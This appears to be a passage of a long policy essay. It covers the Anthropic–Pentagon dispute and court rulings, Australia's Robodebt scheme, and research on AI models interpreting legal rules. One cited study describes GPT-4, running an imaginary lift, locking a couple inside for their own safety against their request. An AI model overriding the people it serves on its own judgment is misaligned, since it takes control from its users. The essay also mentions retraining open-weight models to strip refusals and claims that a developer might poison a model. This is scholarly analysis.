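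Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead make the company supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Lin thought the threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They are easier to reconcile as ways to pressure the company.

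Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would stop a company that makes army uniforms from using Claude for its payroll. A Just Security analysis argued that the ban went far beyond Hegseth's statutory authority, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported it.

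Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why "lawful" did not settle the argument

Much of the surveillance that worried Anthropic may be legal, so the Pentagon's demand may be less modest than it sounds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. Phone apps collect similar records, and data brokers buy and sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought such data, including data from Americans' phones, and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet use.

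The government argues that it isn't searching anyone when it buys data that any company could buy. Critics argue that purchased data can reveal the same trips to a clinic or a church as the phone company's records, so the warrant rule should not depend on who sells the data. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never passed it.

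AI makes the gap in the law more important. A human analyst can follow a few people through millions of location records, but a model could combine those records with purchases and browsing histories to profile almost everyone in them. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress is supposed to fix outdated laws, and that a supplier that forbids legal purchases is making its own, stricter law.

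The weapons restriction raised a similar problem. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons in general, and the main limits are in a Pentagon policy that the defence secretary can rewrite or waive. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, he could therefore expand the permitted uses without asking the supplier.

The customer also gets to interpret the contract term first. Under Executive Order 14215, the officials who use the AI must follow the president's or the attorney general's reading of the law, even if it is secret. A developer that accepted "all lawful uses" might never learn that OLC had written a memo finding a particular use lawful. It could argue in court that the memo was wrong, but only if it knew about the use.

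### The two statutes

Hegseth made the designation under two statutes with separate routes to court. Anthropic challenged the designation under one statute in Lin's district court in San Francisco. Under the other, a company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The statutes' definitions of a supply chain risk look similar, but they differ on whose conduct counts and what that conduct includes.

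| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes, according to both courts | No, according to the majority; the dissent disagreed |
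| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026, by two to one |

Lin interpreted section 3252 as a law about covert attacks. Congress passed it in 2010 out of fear that suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. The government argued that a company this hostile might resort to sabotage. Lin found no "articulable basis" for that fear and noted that many software vendors could hide something in an update.

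The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. After the company explained that it had no access to installed models, the government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that the statute and his department's regulations required. He declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. The regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

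Section 4713 gave the Pentagon wider scope. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that Anthropic's reasons for doing so did not matter. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, because he thought section 3252, unlike section 4713, required one. The rulings are therefore compatible on what the two statutes mean.

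Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government give the same label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she thought Anthropic fit the definition, but it apparently left out the word "not".

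Henderson's reading makes better sense of the sentence as a whole, because almost any supplier "manipulates" its own product in the ordinary sense of the word. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could cover a company merely because it can push out software updates. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in the later statute where the earlier one had "an adversary", and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate.

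The judges also seem to have considered different features of Claude. Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into it, while Lin found that the two restrictions in dispute existed only in the contract. Both could be right, because Anthropic trains all its models to some extent.

Katsas's reading creates a problem for law-following AI. A developer that trains an agent to refuse illegal orders also changes how its product works, and the definition has no exception for refusals that the law requires. The Pentagon would still have to find a significant risk, and a court might object if officials punished a company for preventing crimes. Developers would be much safer under a statute that required agents to refuse illegal orders than they would be relying on a court to object.

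### Where the rulings conflict

The constitutional rulings differed on the government's motive, not on the definitions. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She relied partly on statements by Trump and Hegseth, including Hegseth's complaint of "a master class in arrogance". The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment.

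The judges drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating after Amodei had spoken out. The majority took this as a sign that his statements had not caused the ban. Lin thought it suggested that officials did not really fear sabotage and wanted to punish the company in public while making a deal in private.

Part of the explanation is that Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's boycott as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under section 4713. A failed negotiation could plausibly explain removing Claude from military systems, but it is a much weaker explanation for ordering the housing finance agency to stop using Claude or telling contractors to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic.

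The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. Section 4713 allows an agency to act first if it declares an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth had, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that a hearing afterwards was enough. The same three judges had refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military gets AI during a war.

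Lin did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, which is a separate First Amendment claim from retaliation. She rejected the company's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority. Neither court had to decide whether the two disputed uses would be lawful. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the act would let the government order a developer to remove a restriction.

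On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

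Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Two of the court's three Trump appointees made up the panel's majority, so the full court may well be more sympathetic to Anthropic. The government had also appealed an injunction that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

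For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

### What other developers accepted

Developers had been loosening their military policies for years before this dispute. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, Google let its contract lapse. It also promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the phrase with narrower bans on harming people and developing weapons. In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its military ban so that American defence agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models.

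These companies had reasons besides money. Many of their executives argued that democracies needed the best AI because China's armed forces would have it too. But each company could make the change alone, at any time. A developer's public promise restrains a government only until the developer changes it, unless the promise is also in a contract or statute.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but said it would keep limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by controlling the safety software around the models and running them only in the cloud. Much of the published wording tied those limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei called the agreement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the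 Pentagon as a customer, but critics with no such stake also pointed out that limits based on existing law would not stop the government from buying commercial data.

OpenAI and the Pentagon revised the agreement within days. The new text barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government had bought. On paper, this gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance, so the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some limits beyond what the law required. OpenAI's approach relies more on technical controls than Claude Gov does. Under Katsas's reading of section 4713, those controls could also count as manipulation if a future defence secretary disliked them.

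Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work a few days earlier. In April, *The Information* reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly advised against mass domestic surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without proper human control, but gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If the report is accurate, this wording is closer to a statement of intent than to the restriction Anthropic had insisted on.

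### Whether a company should set the limits

The first argument against Anthropic's position is that voters choose the president and can punish his party for how it uses the military, but have no say over Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. According to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

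This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Another company could use the same freedom to forbid its models from helping to defend Taiwan or investigate the company's investors. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a refusal by one of them restricts the government far more than a refusal by one of fifty tent makers would. If they all adopted the same limits, they could set national policy without a vote.

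Anthropic's side of the argument starts with a company's freedom to decline a sale. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The government was free to buy from someone else, and Lin did not restrict that freedom. A company that may not refuse terms it dislikes is no longer really a supplier. If officials can ruin a company for refusing, private ownership of AI also no longer limits the government's power.

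Manufacturers also know things about their products that customers don't. An aircraft maker can set a maximum take-off weight without claiming authority over how an air force operates. That comparison supports the weapons restriction, since Amodei's main objection was that Claude might make fatal mistakes. It supports the surveillance restriction less well. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he would probably have objected to a perfectly accurate system as well. To that extent, Anthropic was making a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid.

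The supplier's case is therefore strongest when it declines to sell or sets limits based on what its product can safely do, and weaker when it wants to keep deciding disputed cases after the sale, particularly in an emergency. The government can reasonably refuse such terms, but that does not entitle it to punish the company's other customers. It would be better for Congress to write the rules on domestic surveillance, and some bills members introduced after the dispute would put similar limits into law. Until one passes, removing the developer's limits leaves the executive branch to interpret the law for itself.

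### How a government gets past a developer

The simplest way for a customer to avoid a developer's restriction is to switch to another model. After Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A customer can switch quickly when several models are good enough for the job, so one developer's restriction protects the public only if its rivals keep similar ones.

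A clear technical lead gives a developer more protection. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and within weeks senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA were already starting to use it. At the time, the government was still defending its claim that Anthropic was a national security risk. But such a lead may last only months, so it gives the developer time to negotiate but doesn't secure its terms permanently.

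Pressure can influence developers even without a formal order. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that professionals would stop debating the technology's risks openly. Although Anthropic later won in one court, other developers could see how a public refusal might hurt them.

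Anthropic estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-linked customers, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by billions of dollars. It could afford to fight, and the D.C. Circuit majority noted reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A start-up that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would probably have signed, and its investors might have replaced a chief executive who refused. That would be capture by revenue, though outsiders might see only a routine change to a usage policy.

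A government can also avoid the developer altogether. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove refusals. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but the publisher can't see what happens on a classified computer. Anthropic can't see how Claude Gov is used there either. If the Pentagon had stayed under contract and secretly broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out, and it could not have shut the model down.

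## Robodebt and an unlawful reading built into software

A government that builds its own system is not constrained by a supplier's terms. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used its own software to claim back welfare payments that it said people should not have received. Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the debts at A$1.73 billion, claimed from 433,000 people. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic rather than AI and relied on a wrong reading of social security law. It continued for about five years after government lawyers first objected to the method.

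### A$13,000 over 26 fortnights

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so people who work while claiming must report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office holds employers' figures for the whole year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, explains how Robodebt combined the two. The software divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, she had to show that her report was right, and if she couldn't, the department demanded money back.

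Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 from July to December, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The software spreads the A$13,000 evenly over the year and counts A$500 as her income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

Suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real test. Under the statute's fortnightly test she owes nothing, but the software would calculate that she had received A$200 too much each fortnight, because (500 − 100) × 0.5 = 200. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$2,600, and the 10 per cent "recovery fee" the department added brings the total to A$2,860.

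Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$500 every fortnight, and officials had occasionally used it before when other evidence showed a steady income. But people who claim benefits often have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the later public inquiry, pointed out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual jobs. Averaging was least accurate for the people who took those jobs.

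In 2014, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had its own analysis showing that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the people with these debts did owe money, but a different amount.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the most suspicious cases and often asked employers for records. Robodebt required claimants to find the evidence, sometimes for earnings as far back as 2010–11. Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who provided no evidence. But in a 2015 pilot covering 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond, so the department had good reason to expect to use averaging very often.

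### How the legal advice was set aside

The scheme's legal interpretation came from the department's compliance branch. In June 2014 its staff wrote that legislation was "not a barrier", citing a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in particular circumstances. Two officials who later defended that view were not lawyers.

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The legal magazine LSJ reports that the inquiry found no evidence that Human Services received this advice at the time. But in January 2015 Social Services told Human Services directly that it objected.

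Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging and to the need for new legislation from its draft briefing for the minister. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a later version on 20 February 2015, which said that the plan needed legislation but did not clearly explain why. The proposal that went to the cabinet's budget committee the following month did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March, along with many other proposals from the same portfolio.

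In Robodebt, the lawyers were circumvented. Nobody had to dismiss them or change their minds, because the ministers who made the decision never saw the legal question.

The press began attacking the scheme in late 2016. On 6 January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department had never obtained such advice. The inquiry found that the department's permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, then told staff to stop working on his request. Meanwhile Social Services asked someone who had helped write its 2014 advice to reconsider the question, and she wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. According to the inquiry, the new advice was wrong and pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

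Social Services gave the new advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, but at first withheld the old advice. It later sent both and falsely explained that Human Services had changed the scheme in response to the original concerns. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurances and reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Both departments then cited his report as a defence.

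The Department of Social Services received outside legal advice only in 2018, after some of its officials had become worried. The law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft on 14 August concluding that the method was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, gave similar advice in September 2019, nearly five years after the first warning.

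### Losing cases without setting a precedent

People could challenge their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions. At the first level, hearings were private, the department did not normally attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second hearing, which usually led to a published decision.

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had asked the department specific legal questions, but its written reply left two unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. The department decided that it had no grounds to appeal, but it kept using averaging on everybody else. A senior official later accepted that this decision was an admission that Carney was right.

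Many other members reached similar conclusions. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who then led the tribunal, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so roughly 79 per cent questioned the method. Claimants preparing for their own hearings couldn't read any of these decisions. The department had copies of them all. Its duty to litigate fairly required it to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, but it did not. It took the disagreement among members as permission to continue.

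The department also had a strong financial reason not to appeal. When it lost a case in private, it gave up about A$4,000, the average debt (A$1.73 billion divided by 433,000). A published defeat would have put the whole A$1.73 billion at risk. In May 2018 one of the department's reviewers advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The details depend on Australian law, under which tribunal decisions do not bind other tribunal members as court rulings would. But any agency that can correct one person's record without changing the software has the same option, and American agencies have been freer to use it since *Trump v. CASA*.

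### The concession and the compensation

A Federal Court judgment would have been public and much harder to ignore. When Madeleine Masterton sued there in early 2019, the department wiped her debt, which let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded her case. The court declared her debt invalid in an order both sides agreed to, so the government never had to defend averaging in front of a judge.

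By then the department had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). In 2020 the government settled a class action by refunding that money, cancelling unpaid debts and adding A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people, or about A$280 each.

The public inquiry later uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have when they settled, and they went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, bringing its total costs to about A$2.4 billion (both figures are from TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*). SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported the court's approval on 23 June 2026.

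Two months later the company that had financed the lawsuit appealed over its share of the payout, according to Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. In September the government announced a law that would exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and from benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, the compensation could reduce recipients' benefits.

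### The inquiries of 2023 and 2026

A new government set up the inquiry in August 2022 as a Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses to testify. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. According to TRT World, the inquiry attributed at least three suicides to Robodebt.

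Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate, because it did not expect to find significant new evidence (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). It later reversed that decision, and on 11 March 2026 it published findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of the six. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

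The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Campbell and Morrison. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the conflicting legal advice. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed the departments' poor advice. Morrison called the commission's findings a rejection of Holmes's key findings about him. But the commission was deciding whether his conduct was corrupt, which is a narrower question than whether he had done his job properly.

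It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. The case for law-following AI assumes that human officials have something to fear from carrying out illegal policies. Here, officials ran an illegal policy for more than four years, and none of the six had faced prosecution over it by March 2026.

### If an AI agent had raised the debts

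Robodebt's software contained only a formula, not the statute, so it could not detect that the formula was illegal. We therefore can't learn from the scheme whether an AI agent able to read the Social Security Act would have refused to raise the debts. It might have, since the department's lawyers spotted the problem before the scheme began. But Human Services would probably have chosen the agent's legal sources. If it had supplied the 2017 advice as the official reading and left out the tribunal's decisions, the agent would have had a lawyer's approval for averaging income and none of the hundreds of decisions against the practice.

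The scheme is better evidence of how software can hide a legal claim. The calculation used a yearly average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. That assumption is plainly doubtful when written out, but claimants saw only an income figure and a demand to explain it. The American government had classified its reading of "relevant", but nobody had to classify this reading because the software could apply it without anyone publishing a legal argument.

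Staff were already using averaging when they ran Robodebt by hand for its first year, before the online system began in July 2016. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors in 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell, who did not engage with her concerns. The minister for human services then required a manual step before the system used an average, but the staff who carried it out had no authority to reject the method. Software made the scheme much larger and removed some of the people who might have complained, but complaints could help only if someone was willing to act on them.

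### Reforms after Robodebt

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal with the ways officials hid legal advice. The Royal Commission recommended that cabinet proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point. It also recommended that a department that leaves advice in draft record why within three months. The government accepted 56 of the inquiry's 57 recommendations fully or in principle. The other would repeal the exemption that keeps cabinet documents out of freedom-of-information requests. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to cabinet proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place.

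Parliament also replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law, and it can force a department to attend a hearing. Its president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally take into account. The president must also tell ministers about systemic problems, and Parliament revived an independent council to investigate them. Kyrou thinks these changes would have exposed Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that a department could still avoid a panel ruling by settling with the claimant, but the president could warn ministers and the council anyway. That is an improvement, although a warning does not oblige a minister to shut down a system.

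There has been less progress on automated decisions. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider a law opening the rules and algorithms behind them to independent experts, and a body to audit the systems. Consultation on a legal framework closed in January 2025, but by 5 November 2026 the government had set no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September that would require agencies to tell people when a system had made a decision, explain the basis for it and let them ask for a review. People with Robodebts could already ask for a review, so that right would protect other people only if agencies had to change the software after losing a case.

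The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, warned in November that Australia risked repeating Robodebt. One of its examples was a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The group says the tool often underestimates what they need, and assessors are not allowed to correct the result.

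## What happens when AI models interpret rules

Robodebt ran on a formula, but a language model can read a statute, so a government could give an AI agent the text and let it work out what the law requires. Alternatively, programmers could turn the statute into code first, leaving the agent nothing to interpret. Researchers have tried both. Both approaches still involve interpreting the rule, often where the public is unlikely to look.

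### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a family car. Whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is less clear, and a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart thought general words have a core of clear cases and a border of doubtful ones, where an official has to make a choice that logic doesn't determine. Lawyers can argue about "armed enemies" because the phrase has this open texture.

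Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core depends on what a rule is for. Suppose local people want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but if the rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe, a truck that never moves threatens neither. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without asking what it is meant to achieve. But people also disagree about purposes, and if the council wanted to keep the park looking natural, the truck should stay out.

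Lawyers distinguish textualism, which sticks closely to a rule's words, from purposivism, which gives more weight to the rule's aim. Most judges use some of both.

More detailed drafting helps up to a point. The council could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which would allow ordinary bicycles but ban electric wheelchairs. An exception for "mobility aids" would allow the wheelchairs, but someone would then have to decide whether it covers a golf cart driven by a man with a bad knee. Each added phrase settles some cases but introduces new general words, which create doubtful cases of their own. Hart also pointed out that legislators can't foresee everything and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. For example, a council that had never heard of electric toy cars would not have decided whether children's fun matters more than other people's quiet.

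Some laws have to be vague. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) discusses a treaty rule that requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule can be strict or very permissive, depending on what counts as "reasonable". Drafters could list the precautions instead, but new weapons would soon make the list outdated.

### Writing the law as code

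Tax law works well as code, as tax software shows, because most of its inputs are numbers and dates. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to extend this approach to other rules. He writes each rule as a condition and its consequence. Some rules create duties, some give permission, and others turn plain facts into legal ones. For example, signing a contract makes someone an employee, and being an employee permits her to enter the office. The program can list the rules behind each conclusion, which makes it easier to audit.

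His main example is a robot guard dog that must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of a house at night. The code correctly creates that duty for a person 80 metres away and not for one at 150 metres. It doesn't settle whether "stop" means to warn the person, block the way or knock them over.

Translating English into this kind of code is hard. A sentence about who must leave a room became a formula so complicated that Wiles thinks no lawyer will ever write one like it. He therefore asked GPT-4, in the version available on 11 January 2024, to translate four sentences.

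| English rule | What GPT-4's code did |
|---|---|
| People who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room | Ordered everyone out, including someone with a tie who was not blond |
| Every man must run | Worked, but assumed that anyone it was given was a man |
| If a manager has to do something, the secretary must write it in the agenda | Created the duty even for someone who was not a manager |
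| A satellite must be more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

Three of the four translations ran and looked plausible but applied a different rule from the English one. The satellite test calculates a distance of zero for a spacecraft 400 km directly above the station. In the secretary example, GPT-4 wrote the correct expected answer in a comment, but its code gave a different one. Wiles accepted all three translations at the time and found the mistakes only when he prepared his 2026 paper.

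This was one session with one model and no repeats, and Wiles expects newer models to translate better. He worries more about the type of mistake than its frequency. People notice when a program crashes, but they may not notice one that runs smoothly while applying the wrong rule, as Robodebt's did for years. Tests can also be wrong, and some of the guard dog's original tests reported failures when its rules were working properly. Wiles recommends that models draft the code, formal tests check it, and people make the final decision, but few people have the knowledge of both law and programming that this would require.

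He also accepts that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to translate into code, because drafters chose them to leave room for judgment. A programmer can ask a person to decide each time whether something was reasonable, or replace the word with a number or a list. With the second option, the programmer decides in advance what the word means. If "armed enemies" becomes a list of organisations, whoever edits the list decides when soldiers may be sent to polling places.

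### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies how AI models interpret rules written in ordinary language. It begins with an example in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The researchers told GPT-4 about a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later interpreted the same law differently and released them, on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

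For the main experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They used a panel of five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, as interpreters and asked them whether real conversations between people and chatbots each complied with a given rule.

He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a share *p* of the interpreters think a conversation complies, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Entropy is 0 when all five interpreters agree, about 0.72 when one dissents, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The maximum is 1, for an even split, which is impossible with five interpreters.

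For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in over 85 per cent of conversations for two of the rules, one on equal treatment and the other on showing a desire only for humanity's benefit. Those rules are vaguer than most statutes, so a panel of models reading the tax code would probably agree more often.

The researchers first tried to reduce disagreement by telling the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 instructions based on methods lawyers use, including a narrow reading tied to a rule's words and a broad one tied to its purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Most of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions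 about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about benefiting humanity.

Without instructions on which interpretive method to use, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, though most read a rule against offending non-western cultures narrowly. An agency that doesn't choose a method therefore gets the default tendencies of the model it buys.

The second remedy was to rewrite the five rules for which the 12 methods produced the most disagreement. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations using each of the 12 methods in turn, to simulate 12 interpreters. The researchers looked for wordings that reduced disagreement without changing the rule too much.

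| Subject of the rule | Change in wording | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" became "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" became "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect the right" became "not contain any content that violates the right" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
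| Threats to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

When one of 12 interpreters dissents, the entropy is about 0.41. The original rule on threats to humanity therefore caused about as much disagreement as if one interpreter had dissented in every conversation. After the revision, the disagreement fell to about what it would be if one interpreter had dissented in one of every 12 conversations.

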